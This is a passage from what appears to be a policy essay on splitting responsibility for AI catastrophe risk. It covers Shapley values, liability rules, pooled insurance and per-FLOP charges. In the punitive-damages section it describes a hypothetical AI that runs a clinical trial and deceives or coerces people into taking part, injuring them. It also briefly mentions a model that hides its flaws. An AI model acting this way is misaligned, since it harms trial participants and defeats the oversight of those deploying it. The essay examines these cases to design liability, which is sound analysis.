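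If all developers are alike, the imaginary groups don't matter, because symmetry gives everyone an equal share whatever the risk of a smaller group would be. If they differ, these groups can decide the result. In the earlier example of a careful developer competing with careless rivals, the total risk was 22%, and it would have risen to 30% if the careful developer had dropped out. Treating the rivals as one contributor, the calculation is:

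| | Arrives first | Arrives second | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Rivals | 30 | 12 | 21 |

The careful developer gets a positive share of 1 point, although its presence lowers the total risk by 8 points. The share is an average that gives half its weight to a hypothetical world in which the developer has no rivals and poses a 10% risk by itself. That may be a fair basis for a charge, since the company does build a dangerous system, but it would be a very poor basis for deciding whether the company should quit.

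The inputs are also open to dispute. Suppose experts agree that the total risk from A, B and C is 6%, but some estimate higher risks for the smaller runs, 4% for A's and 5% for B's. The Shapley shares of A, B and C then change from 0.33, 0.83 and 4.83 percentage points to 1.33, 1.83 and 2.83. A's share quadruples, although neither the total risk nor anyone's compute has changed. C would therefore have an interest in arguing that the danger begins at small scale, while A would have an interest in arguing that it begins at the frontier.

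### Dividing a bill and making a decision

Sempere wants people to use Shapley values to make decisions as well as to assign credit. In the essay's first example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give away. Project P produces 15 units of benefit if both give to it and nothing otherwise. If they fund separate projects, each project produces 10. A donor who counts only the difference her own gift makes will credit herself with 15 units for P and 10 for a separate project. If Alice and Bob both reason this way, they will fund P and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for the separate projects, so choosing by Shapley value leads to the better outcome.

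In the example closest to AI risk, ten people replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, a loss of 10 million units. Each person makes no difference, because the other nine would have done it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each a loss of 1 million. Similarly, it gives Newton and Leibniz half the credit each for inventing calculus, although either would have invented it without the other.

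Critics replied that this gives the wrong answer once other people's choices are settled. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back, Alice can produce 15 units by joining him or 10 by going elsewhere. She should join him, even though her share would be only 7.5. In the GPT-2 case, suppose nine people have released the model and the tenth would gain something worth 500,000 units by doing the same. Turning this down to avoid a 1 million unit share of the harm would achieve nothing, because the harm has already happened.

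Defenders of the Shapley value answer that only people whose decisions are still open count as contributors, and choices nobody can change are treated as background. If Bob's money is treated as fixed, Alice is the only contributor and her Shapley value equals the difference she makes. This seems right, and it makes the rule much more useful before the damage than after. Suppose nobody has released GPT-2 yet and ten people would each gain 500,000 from doing so, for a total gain of 5 million and total damage of 10 million. They will all refrain if each counts a 1 million share of the damage as a loss, but they will all release it if each counts only the damage their own release adds and expects the others to go ahead.

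But treating everyone's decision as open doesn't guarantee a good choice. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* discusses three vaccine teams, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The numbers are the same as for three developers who each pose a 50% risk. The total is 87.5%, but the leave-one-out figures add up to only 37.5%. The Shapley value divides the full 87.5%, giving each team 29.2%.

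In the comments on the post, a reader adds costs to the example. If a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2, two teams produce an expected net benefit of 2 and three teams produce only 1. Each of the three teams still has a Shapley value of a third, so if teams go ahead whenever their Shapley value is positive, all three will take part, which is one too many. The post's author later accepted that Shapley values are the wrong tool for choosing what to fund.

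The argument that rivals would train the same model anyway depends on whether a rival has already released an equivalent one. If so, a developer can take that release as given and ask how much risk a second model adds. If several companies are still deciding, none of them can treat the others' runs as fixed without reproducing the GPT-2 problem. A company deciding whether to train should forecast what its decision would change, including its effect on the other companies. The Shapley value is instead a way to divide a total once someone has to pay for it.

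### Cartels and banks

Courts and financial supervisors already face this task. When companies form a cartel and raise their prices, EU law lets a customer recover the whole loss from any one of them. That company can then claim money from the others according to their "relative responsibility" for the harm, which the law does not define. Napel and Welter propose using the Shapley value to measure it.

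The method requires an estimate of what the customer would have paid if only some of the companies had colluded. A single company has no one to collude with and can't raise prices, so its harm is zero. The two members of a two-company cartel therefore always share the damages equally, even if their sales are unequal. The case of the pathogen and the laboratory has the same structure.

In a cartel with three or more members, even companies of the same size can have different shares. Napel and Welter imagine cement plants spaced evenly around a lake. A plant in the north has little effect on what builders in the south pay, so it bears less responsibility for their losses than a southern plant does. In their basic model of identical companies with differentiated products, the company that made the sale gets more than an equal share of its own customers' overcharge, but never more than half.

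Differences in competition can reverse this. In one of Napel and Welter's examples, companies 1 and 2 compete closely with each other and only weakly with company 3. Company 3 is responsible for 29.8% of the overcharge on its own product, and each of the others for 35.1%, because most of the price increase came from ending the competition between companies 1 and 2. Napel and Welter conclude that market shares are usually a poor guide to responsibility. Training compute is an equally poor guide to what would have happened without a given company.

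Economists can estimate prices for cartels that never existed because they have sales data from before, during and after the real one, and models similar to those competition authorities use to judge mergers. There are no such sales data for an AI catastrophe.

Banking is a closer comparison because it also deals with disasters that may not happen. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) explain in *The systemic importance of financial institutions* that regulators have to set safety rules with the whole financial system in mind but apply them to one bank at a time. Their follow-up paper, *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (2010), uses game theory to divide the system's risk among banks so that their shares add up exactly to the total. The method can also allow for doubts about whether the risk model is correct.

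In a later version, *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value*, Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016) prove that in their model a bank's share of the risk grows more than proportionally with its size, all else equal. Similarly, C uses 71% of the compute and gets 81% of the risk, but this follows from the risk figures I assumed for the example's three runs rather than from a theorem.

*Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* (Garratt, Webber and Willison) studies a banking system that is in danger once its combined losses pass a critical threshold. This resembles the model in which the world's total compute determines the danger, and the paper also uses a generalised Shapley value. But supervisors can check a bank's loans and past losses, so the inputs are far more reliable than any estimate of how close an AI developer is to a threshold.

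### Historical emissions

Climate negotiators have argued for decades about how to divide responsibility for a global harm. In 1997, during the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed dividing emission cuts among industrialised countries according to how much each country's past emissions had raised the global temperature. Governments negotiated their targets instead, but the Brazilian Proposal prompted years of research into how to calculate each country's contribution.

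Part of the difficulty is physical, because warming rises roughly with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide in the air, so the same amount of gas has less effect when the air already contains more. Suppose that doubling the concentration warms the planet by 3°C, and that two groups of countries each add 70 parts per million to the pre-industrial level of 280. The first addition causes about 1.0°C of eventual warming and the second about 0.8°C. Dividing the warming by order of arrival makes the countries that industrialised early responsible for more warming per tonne. Leave-one-out assigns each group 0.8°C and leaves 0.2°C unassigned, while the Shapley value assigns each about 0.9°C.

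The shares also depend on choices unrelated to physics. Counting emissions from 1850 instead of 1990 gives a larger share to countries that industrialised early, and including deforestation gives a larger share to countries that have recently cleared a lot of forest. People also disagree about whether a country should be held responsible for emissions it produced when few people knew they were harmful.

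A history of AI risk would need a starting date too. If it began in 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, Google would get a share of the risk from every language model that other companies have built on that design.

### Degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in 2004. They start from the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular person's action:

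degree of responsibility = 1 / (number of changes + 1)

If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters' votes decides the result without any other vote changing, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

This measure handles overdetermination well. If the danger threshold lies below A's run, all three developers would have caused the catastrophe. It would depend on any one of them only if the other two hadn't trained their models. That takes two changes, so each developer's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If only B's and C's runs are above the threshold, B and C each have a degree of 1/2, and if only C's run is above it, C has a degree of 1. Multiplying these degrees by the probabilities of the three cases (1%, 1% and 4%)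 and adding the results for each developer gives A 0.33 percentage points, B 0.83 and C 4.83, the same as their Shapley values.

The two measures differ when a catastrophe needs several contributors together. The 4% risk required both the pathogen model and the automated laboratory. Each company therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 and answers for all 4 points, while the Shapley value assigns each of them 2. Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to one, so they are unsuitable for dividing a bill. They may be closer to how people judge wrongdoing, though, since two people who commit a murder together don't each get half the blame.

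Chockler and Halpern keep blame separate from responsibility and base it on what someone believed before acting.

### Control, benefit and the capacity to prevent harm

Causal shares can produce odd results if they are the only basis for responsibility. *AI distribution and Shapley value* (Mulligan, 2026) applies the Shapley value to AI companies' income. It separates what the companies add to their models, such as fine-tuning, from what others contributed, including many of the algorithms and the public training data. Mulligan concludes that the income the companies deserve is plausibly small and argues for taxing the rest.

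If the division in Mulligan's paper, which concerns money, were applied to harm, an AI company could claim that most of the responsibility for its model belongs to the people who wrote the training data. Those people contributed causally, but they had no say in whether the company trained the model, and most could not have known about it. A company that wanted to keep the profits but share responsibility for the harm would have to explain why the two should be divided by different rules.

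The most obvious objection to the company's claim is that it had control, since its managers could have cancelled the run and the writers could not. Control also distinguishes the chip maker, which chooses its customers, from an engineer's landlord.

Responsibility can also be based on benefit. Shareholders may have no influence over a training run but still profit from it, so it seems fair to make them pay some of the cost of the risk. Companies that use AI heavily but train nothing would also owe a share on this basis, while a researcher who gives a dangerous model away for free would owe very little.

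Those who can prevent a harm often did nothing to cause it. A government that could require better safeguards has a responsibility to act even if it has never trained a model. This kind of responsibility concerns what people should do in the future, so it differs from a causal share, which measures how much risk they have already added.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who is responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of an obligation to lead efforts against the risk, the skills and resources to do so, and causal influence on the harm.

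| Group | Typical median responsibility, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 |
| Members of the public affected by AI | 2–3 |

The experts also rated AI users' responsibility as moderate at most, although they considered users and the affected public the most vulnerable to nearly all of the risks. They gave providers of computing power, cloud services and data comparatively low ratings. In the four-contributor example above, by contrast, the chip maker's Shapley share was larger than all the developers' shares combined. The experts evidently did not consider a supplier primarily responsible for a risk just because it was necessary for that risk.

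These ratings can't serve as shares of the risk because they don't have to add up to a fixed total. Developers and governments can both score 5 for the same risk. Each rating also combines obligation, capability and causal influence, so we can't tell whether developers scored highly because they create the risk or because they are best placed to reduce it. Governments scored highly too, although few of them train frontier models, which suggests that causal influence was not decisive.

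Respondents in the study also estimated how likely each risk is to cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and about 12% if they take practical, cost-effective precautions. The difference depends on the actions of several groups. A developer might build safeguards only because a government requires them, and the requirement would achieve nothing if no developer could meet it. Dividing the credit for preventing a catastrophe therefore raises the same problems as dividing the risk.

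## Liability, pooled insurance and charges on compute

Courts usually divide responsibility after someone has been hurt, and they may not know who caused the harm. Their standard test for causation has the same weakness as leave-one-out risk.

### When the usual test clears everyone

A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This is easy to show when a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist. But suppose two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway.

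In the earlier case of three independent developers with a 10% risk each, the but-for test would clear every developer in about a tenth of the catastrophes, because in those cases more than one developer would have caused the catastrophe. If the three systems shared a single fatal flaw, the test would clear every developer in all of the catastrophes.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem with a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. If one mine had protected him, the other four would still have made him ill. Each mine's operator can therefore argue that its negligence changed nothing, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. An AI company that weakens its safeguards because a rival's are weak could be in the same position. It would also struggle to call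 the harm unforeseeable, since it had once taken precautions against that harm.

### How courts divide the harm

Joint and several liability, the rule from the cartel cases, lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one responsible party. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would apply this rule to AI when nobody can separate the contributions of several companies. Even under this rule, a court still has to decide who is responsible.

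Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue makers that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills.

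In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Medical science couldn't show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that an employer could be liable for materially increasing the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v. Corus*, it ruled that each employer owed only a share of the damages, based on how much it had contributed to the risk, as measured by the length and intensity of the exposure. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, because many of the employers no longer existed and victims would have lost those shares.

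The same difficulty would arise if an AI company went bankrupt. Suppose an attacker uses models from three companies, A, B and C, to cause $90 billion of damage. The companies have 20%, 30% and 50% of the market and created 10%, 30% and 60% of the risk. C is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

| Rule | A owes | B owes | C owes | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Up to $90 billion | Up to $90 billion | Up to $90 billion | Nothing, if A and B can pay |
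| Market share | $18 billion | $27 billion | $45 billion | $45 billion |
| Share of the risk | $9 billion | $27 billion | $54 billion | $54 billion |

Courts could divide liability for DES by market share because every company sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ in capabilities and safeguards, so a company with half the users may have created much more or less than half the risk. *Barker* is closer to what an AI case would need, but a court can estimate how long someone worked with asbestos far more easily than how much danger a model added.

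The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. A company's liability isn't reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. Courts must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive still requires a causal link between the defect and the damage, so it doesn't clearly settle cases where a rival's product would have done the same harm. It also leaves how the companies divide liability among themselves largely to national law.

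None of these rules helps someone whom a company has put at risk but not yet harmed. Even in *Fairchild*, which goes furthest, the workers were already ill.

### Why damages come too late for a catastrophe

Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 0.1% risk of a disaster that would kill a million people. At $10 million per life, a value that US agencies commonly use, the damage would be $10 trillion and the expected harm $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $100 million. A precaution that halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the company's expected liability by only $50 million. If the precaution cost $1 billion, a company that cared only about money would not take it.

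Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that damage beyond the point of bankruptcy no longer affects the company's finances. Insurance wouldn't cover the rest of the damage either. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that a company could buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover. All US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, roughly a ninth of the damage in the example. If the catastrophe were extinction, no claimants or courts would remain.

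Trout nevertheless concludes that judgment-proofness isn't the industry's main problem. He gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfident founders and the damage that one company's accident would do to every company's reputation. He bases this conclusion on whether developers could pay $20 billion. In mid-2025, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while several start-ups probably could not. That is a sensible test of what insurers can fix, but no developer could cover a $10 trillion loss.

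In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out another obstacle for claimants in the United States. They usually have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and current law doesn't count refraining from building the system as one. Weil would apply strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness and already covers abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. He doubts that joint and several liability would help much when damages would bankrupt a defendant, and estimates that it would raise the largest payable loss less than tenfold.

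### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still can. If an AI system causes a smaller harm related to an uninsurable danger, a court would add punitive damages based on the catastrophe that might have happened.

His *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and the drug injures them. The company presumably believed that the system was safe, and it was lucky that the system revealed its flaw in a survivable way. Weil calculates each claimant's punitive damages as:

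punitive damages = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. Cₚ is the claimant's loss, and Cₜ is the total expected loss for which victims could collect. Eₚ measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Eₚ is 1 if halving the expected injury also halves that risk, and 0.2 if halving the injury cuts the risk by 10%. Eₐ is the average of this figure over all the injuries.

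Suppose that training and using the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If we count only the 340 million people in the United States and value each life at $10 million, N is $3.4 billion. A claimant with a tenth of the losses would receive $340 million if her injury were as closely related to the extinction risk as the average injury, and $170 million if it were half as closely related.

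The formula's result depends on whether Cₜ is the loss the company should have expected or the loss that occurred. If the incident had a 10% chance of happening, the actual loss is ten times the expected loss. Using the expected loss, the company pays $34 billion after an incident and nothing otherwise, which averages $3.4 billion, equal to N. Weil defines Cₜ as the expected loss but suggests estimating it from the harm actually done. With that estimate, the company would pay $3.4 billion after an incident, or only $340 million on average. For the average to equal N, damages have to grow as near misses become rarer, and eventually the company can't pay those either.

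Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if companies expect few warning incidents, and that it might lead them to eliminate small incidents without reducing the larger danger. He therefore wants courts to give heavy weight to how closely the small incidents are related to the larger danger, so that a company doesn't get a discount just because its model hides its flaws better.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to punitive damages based on unrealised risks. The damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, suitable smaller harms may be hard to find, courts' risk estimates would be erratic, and a company might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to make its systems safer. Weil concedes much of the legal difficulty, since US courts currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based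 them on unrealised risks. He thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than a change by the courts.

Other critics question how much liability can achieve. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. But in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he acknowledges that liability can't reasonably make a laboratory pay for harm that occurs because its progress led rivals to hurry. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, this effect on rivals could be a developer's entire contribution to the risk.

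### The nuclear industry's shared bill

Weil has also proposed that developers carry liability insurance, with requirements that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. The American nuclear industry has combined compulsory insurance with shared liability for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large nuclear power site now carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators all owe retrospective premiums of up to about $158 million per reactor, payable at no more than about $25 million a year. With roughly 95 reactors, this second layer is worth about $15 billion.

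The maximum premium is the same for every large reactor, however safe it is. A company with one reactor would therefore bear only about 1% of the second-layer cost of its own accident. This does little to make the company more careful, but it gives every operator a financial interest in the others' safety.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the nuclear power industry supervises itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. In one case, the institute helped get a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing their board and the regulator warnings that the company had ignored. Trout attributes this self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the threat of government action. The retrospective premiums may have helped, but the case doesn't establish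 that they did.

Trout would make frontier developers strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. This liability would be capped and exclusive, meaning victims couldn't sue suppliers or users. He thinks a cap far above $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful. He would also make insurance compulsory, partly because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk, and premiums would make them pay according to someone else's estimate.

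Under the proposal in Trout's 2025 article, only a few frontier developers would have to insure themselves. They would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and couldn't buy it from their own subsidiaries. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, and he expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. He therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening them with a compulsory pool run by insurance companies if they don't. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it didn't fund the research.

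*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also recommends a mutual, along with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. The price of such bonds might indicate how large investors think the risk is. It could indicate little about the risk of extinction, though, because nobody would be left to collect the payout.

A pool of five AI developers would need $3 billion from each to match the $15 billion that reactors provide in the nuclear pool. The developers would also be more likely to fail together than the nuclear pool's members. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that ordinary insurance breaks down when many customers depend on the same model, because one failure leads all of them to claim at once. Developers that use similar methods could face the same problem, and a flaw shared by every member would leave no unaffected company to pay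 for the damage.

### Making rivals pay

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes shared residual liability. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. A formula would estimate each company's riskiness from inputs such as compute and AI revenue. American banks similarly pay for deposit insurance according to measures of their financial risk.

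The three developers, A, B and C, used 1, 3 and 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP for their runs. Suppose C causes $500 billion of damage and can pay only $200 billion. If A and B split the remaining $300 billion in proportion to their compute, A owes $75 billion and B owes $225 billion. If C has a 0.1% chance of causing this disaster, B's expected cost is $225 million, and halving the risk would reduce that by about $112 million. B therefore has a reason to inspect C's precautions or give C better safety tools.

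C would lose the same $200 billion with or without the scheme. Its incentives change only because its rivals put pressure on it and it would owe most of the bill if A or B failed. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring each other, sharing safety research or setting up a mutual, as many large American law firms have done. This could also ease OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know whether its rivals apply comparable standards.

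The scheme still depends on a good measure of riskiness. Neither compute nor revenue reflects how secure a company's test environments are, so a developer that made them more secure would pay the same share. A pool of all frontier developers would also struggle to cover a loss as large as that from COVID-19, which cost the United States $16 trillion by an estimate Friedman cites.

Governments could cover losses that the industry can't. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that companies could then keep their profits while the public bears the losses, and could have less reason to be careful.

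### What a sliver of risk is worth

A charge collected before a training run avoids the problem of collecting damages after a catastrophe. Setting the charge requires a price for risk. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, uses the same value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. For 340 million people, the total is $34 trillion.

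A risk of 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, is worth $100 per person:

340 million people × $100 = $34 billion

The smaller figure is easier to defend. Economists usually infer the value of a life from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk, such as the extra wages workers get for a dangerous job. Hardly anyone could pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, but most people could pay $100.

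Jones estimates how much society should spend on reducing the risk, which also depends on how well the spending works. In most of his scenarios, it should spend at least 1% of national income a year, even without counting future generations. The same valuation gives the charge that would make a developer bear the cost of the risk it imposes on Americans, though Jones doesn't propose a tax on developers. Counting everyone in the world at the same value per life would make the charge about 24 times higher.

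Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). A month earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The table compares possible charges with $70 billion of annual revenue.

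| Risk added by a run | Charge | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 percentage points | $3.4 billion | 5% |
| 0.001 percentage points | $34 billion | 49% |
| 0.01 percentage points | $340 billion | Almost 5 times |
| 1 percentage point | $34 trillion | Almost 500 times |
| 1.6 percentage points | $54 trillion | Almost 800 times |

The last row is the risk of doubling the compute record on the log-uniform prior. No company could pay that charge, so it would amount to a ban. Even the charge for a risk of 0.002 percentage points would cost a company nearly a year's revenue. Charges and caps therefore lead to different results only if a run's risk is around one in 50,000 or less. This threshold also depends on developers' revenue. According to Trout, OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion in 2025, so a $34 billion charge would have taken more than two and a half years of revenue then,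 compared with about six months now.

Within that range, a charge has the advantage of letting a company go ahead if the run is valuable enough. But the company compares the charge only with its own profits. If a model would bring the public large medical benefits that the company couldn't get paid for, the full charge might stop a run worth doing.

Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that limits on quantity tend to work better than prices when a small excess would cause a disproportionate increase in harm. A danger threshold is an extreme case, because a charge set slightly too low could let through the training run that crosses it. Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax doesn't forbid an activity, so companies may continue as long as it remains profitable after tax. A cap could also be set too high, because governments would have to choose it without knowing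 where the threshold is.

Faivre and Cen point out that governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, that the money could pay for oversight of AI, and that the US Senate can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while most other legislation needs 60 votes. But they warn that companies could move their computing to a country without the tax.

### When a charge per FLOP misses

The easiest charge to collect would be a fixed amount per FLOP. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions such a tax, although its purpose is to make AI more efficient. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP carries a risk of 0.001 percentage points and one of 10²⁷ carries 0.002. The extra 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP add $34 billion of expected harm, so a government would set the charge at $3.8 billion per 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at about $70 million, so the charge would be more than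 50 times that cost.

The next table shows how much harm an extra 10²⁶ FLOP would add under each of the three earlier curves, with the step again at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Run before the addition | Charge | Harm if risk follows a straight line | Harm if it follows the logarithm | Harm if it follows a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $10.2 billion | 0 |
| 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $3.0 billion | $34 billion |
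| 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.6 billion | 0 |

The charge matches the harm each run adds only if risk rises in a straight line with compute. If risk rises with the logarithm of compute, the developer of the smallest run pays for little more than a third of the harm the run adds, and the developer of the largest pays more than twice what it should. If risk rises in a single step, the developer that crosses the threshold pays for a ninth of the harm, and the others pay for harm they don't add.

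Under a charge per FLOP, a developer that trained an equally dangerous model with a sixth of the compute would also pay only a sixth of the charge. To prevent this, Trout proposes a compulsory government insurance programme in which developers pay a fee for each training run based on effective compute, though officials would have to estimate how much algorithms have improved.

Even a perfect measure of effective compute would leave out how carefully a company works. Trout points to an old nuclear indemnity scheme that charged each plant a fixed amount per unit of maximum power output. An operator could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running its reactor more safely.

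Trout would instead base the fees on a regular survey of experts, including developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Under certain conditions, honest answers earn the most if most other people are honest too. Because developers would gain from reporting low risks, the government could ignore a company's answers when setting that company's fee. The method could make experts more honest without making them better at predicting catastrophes.
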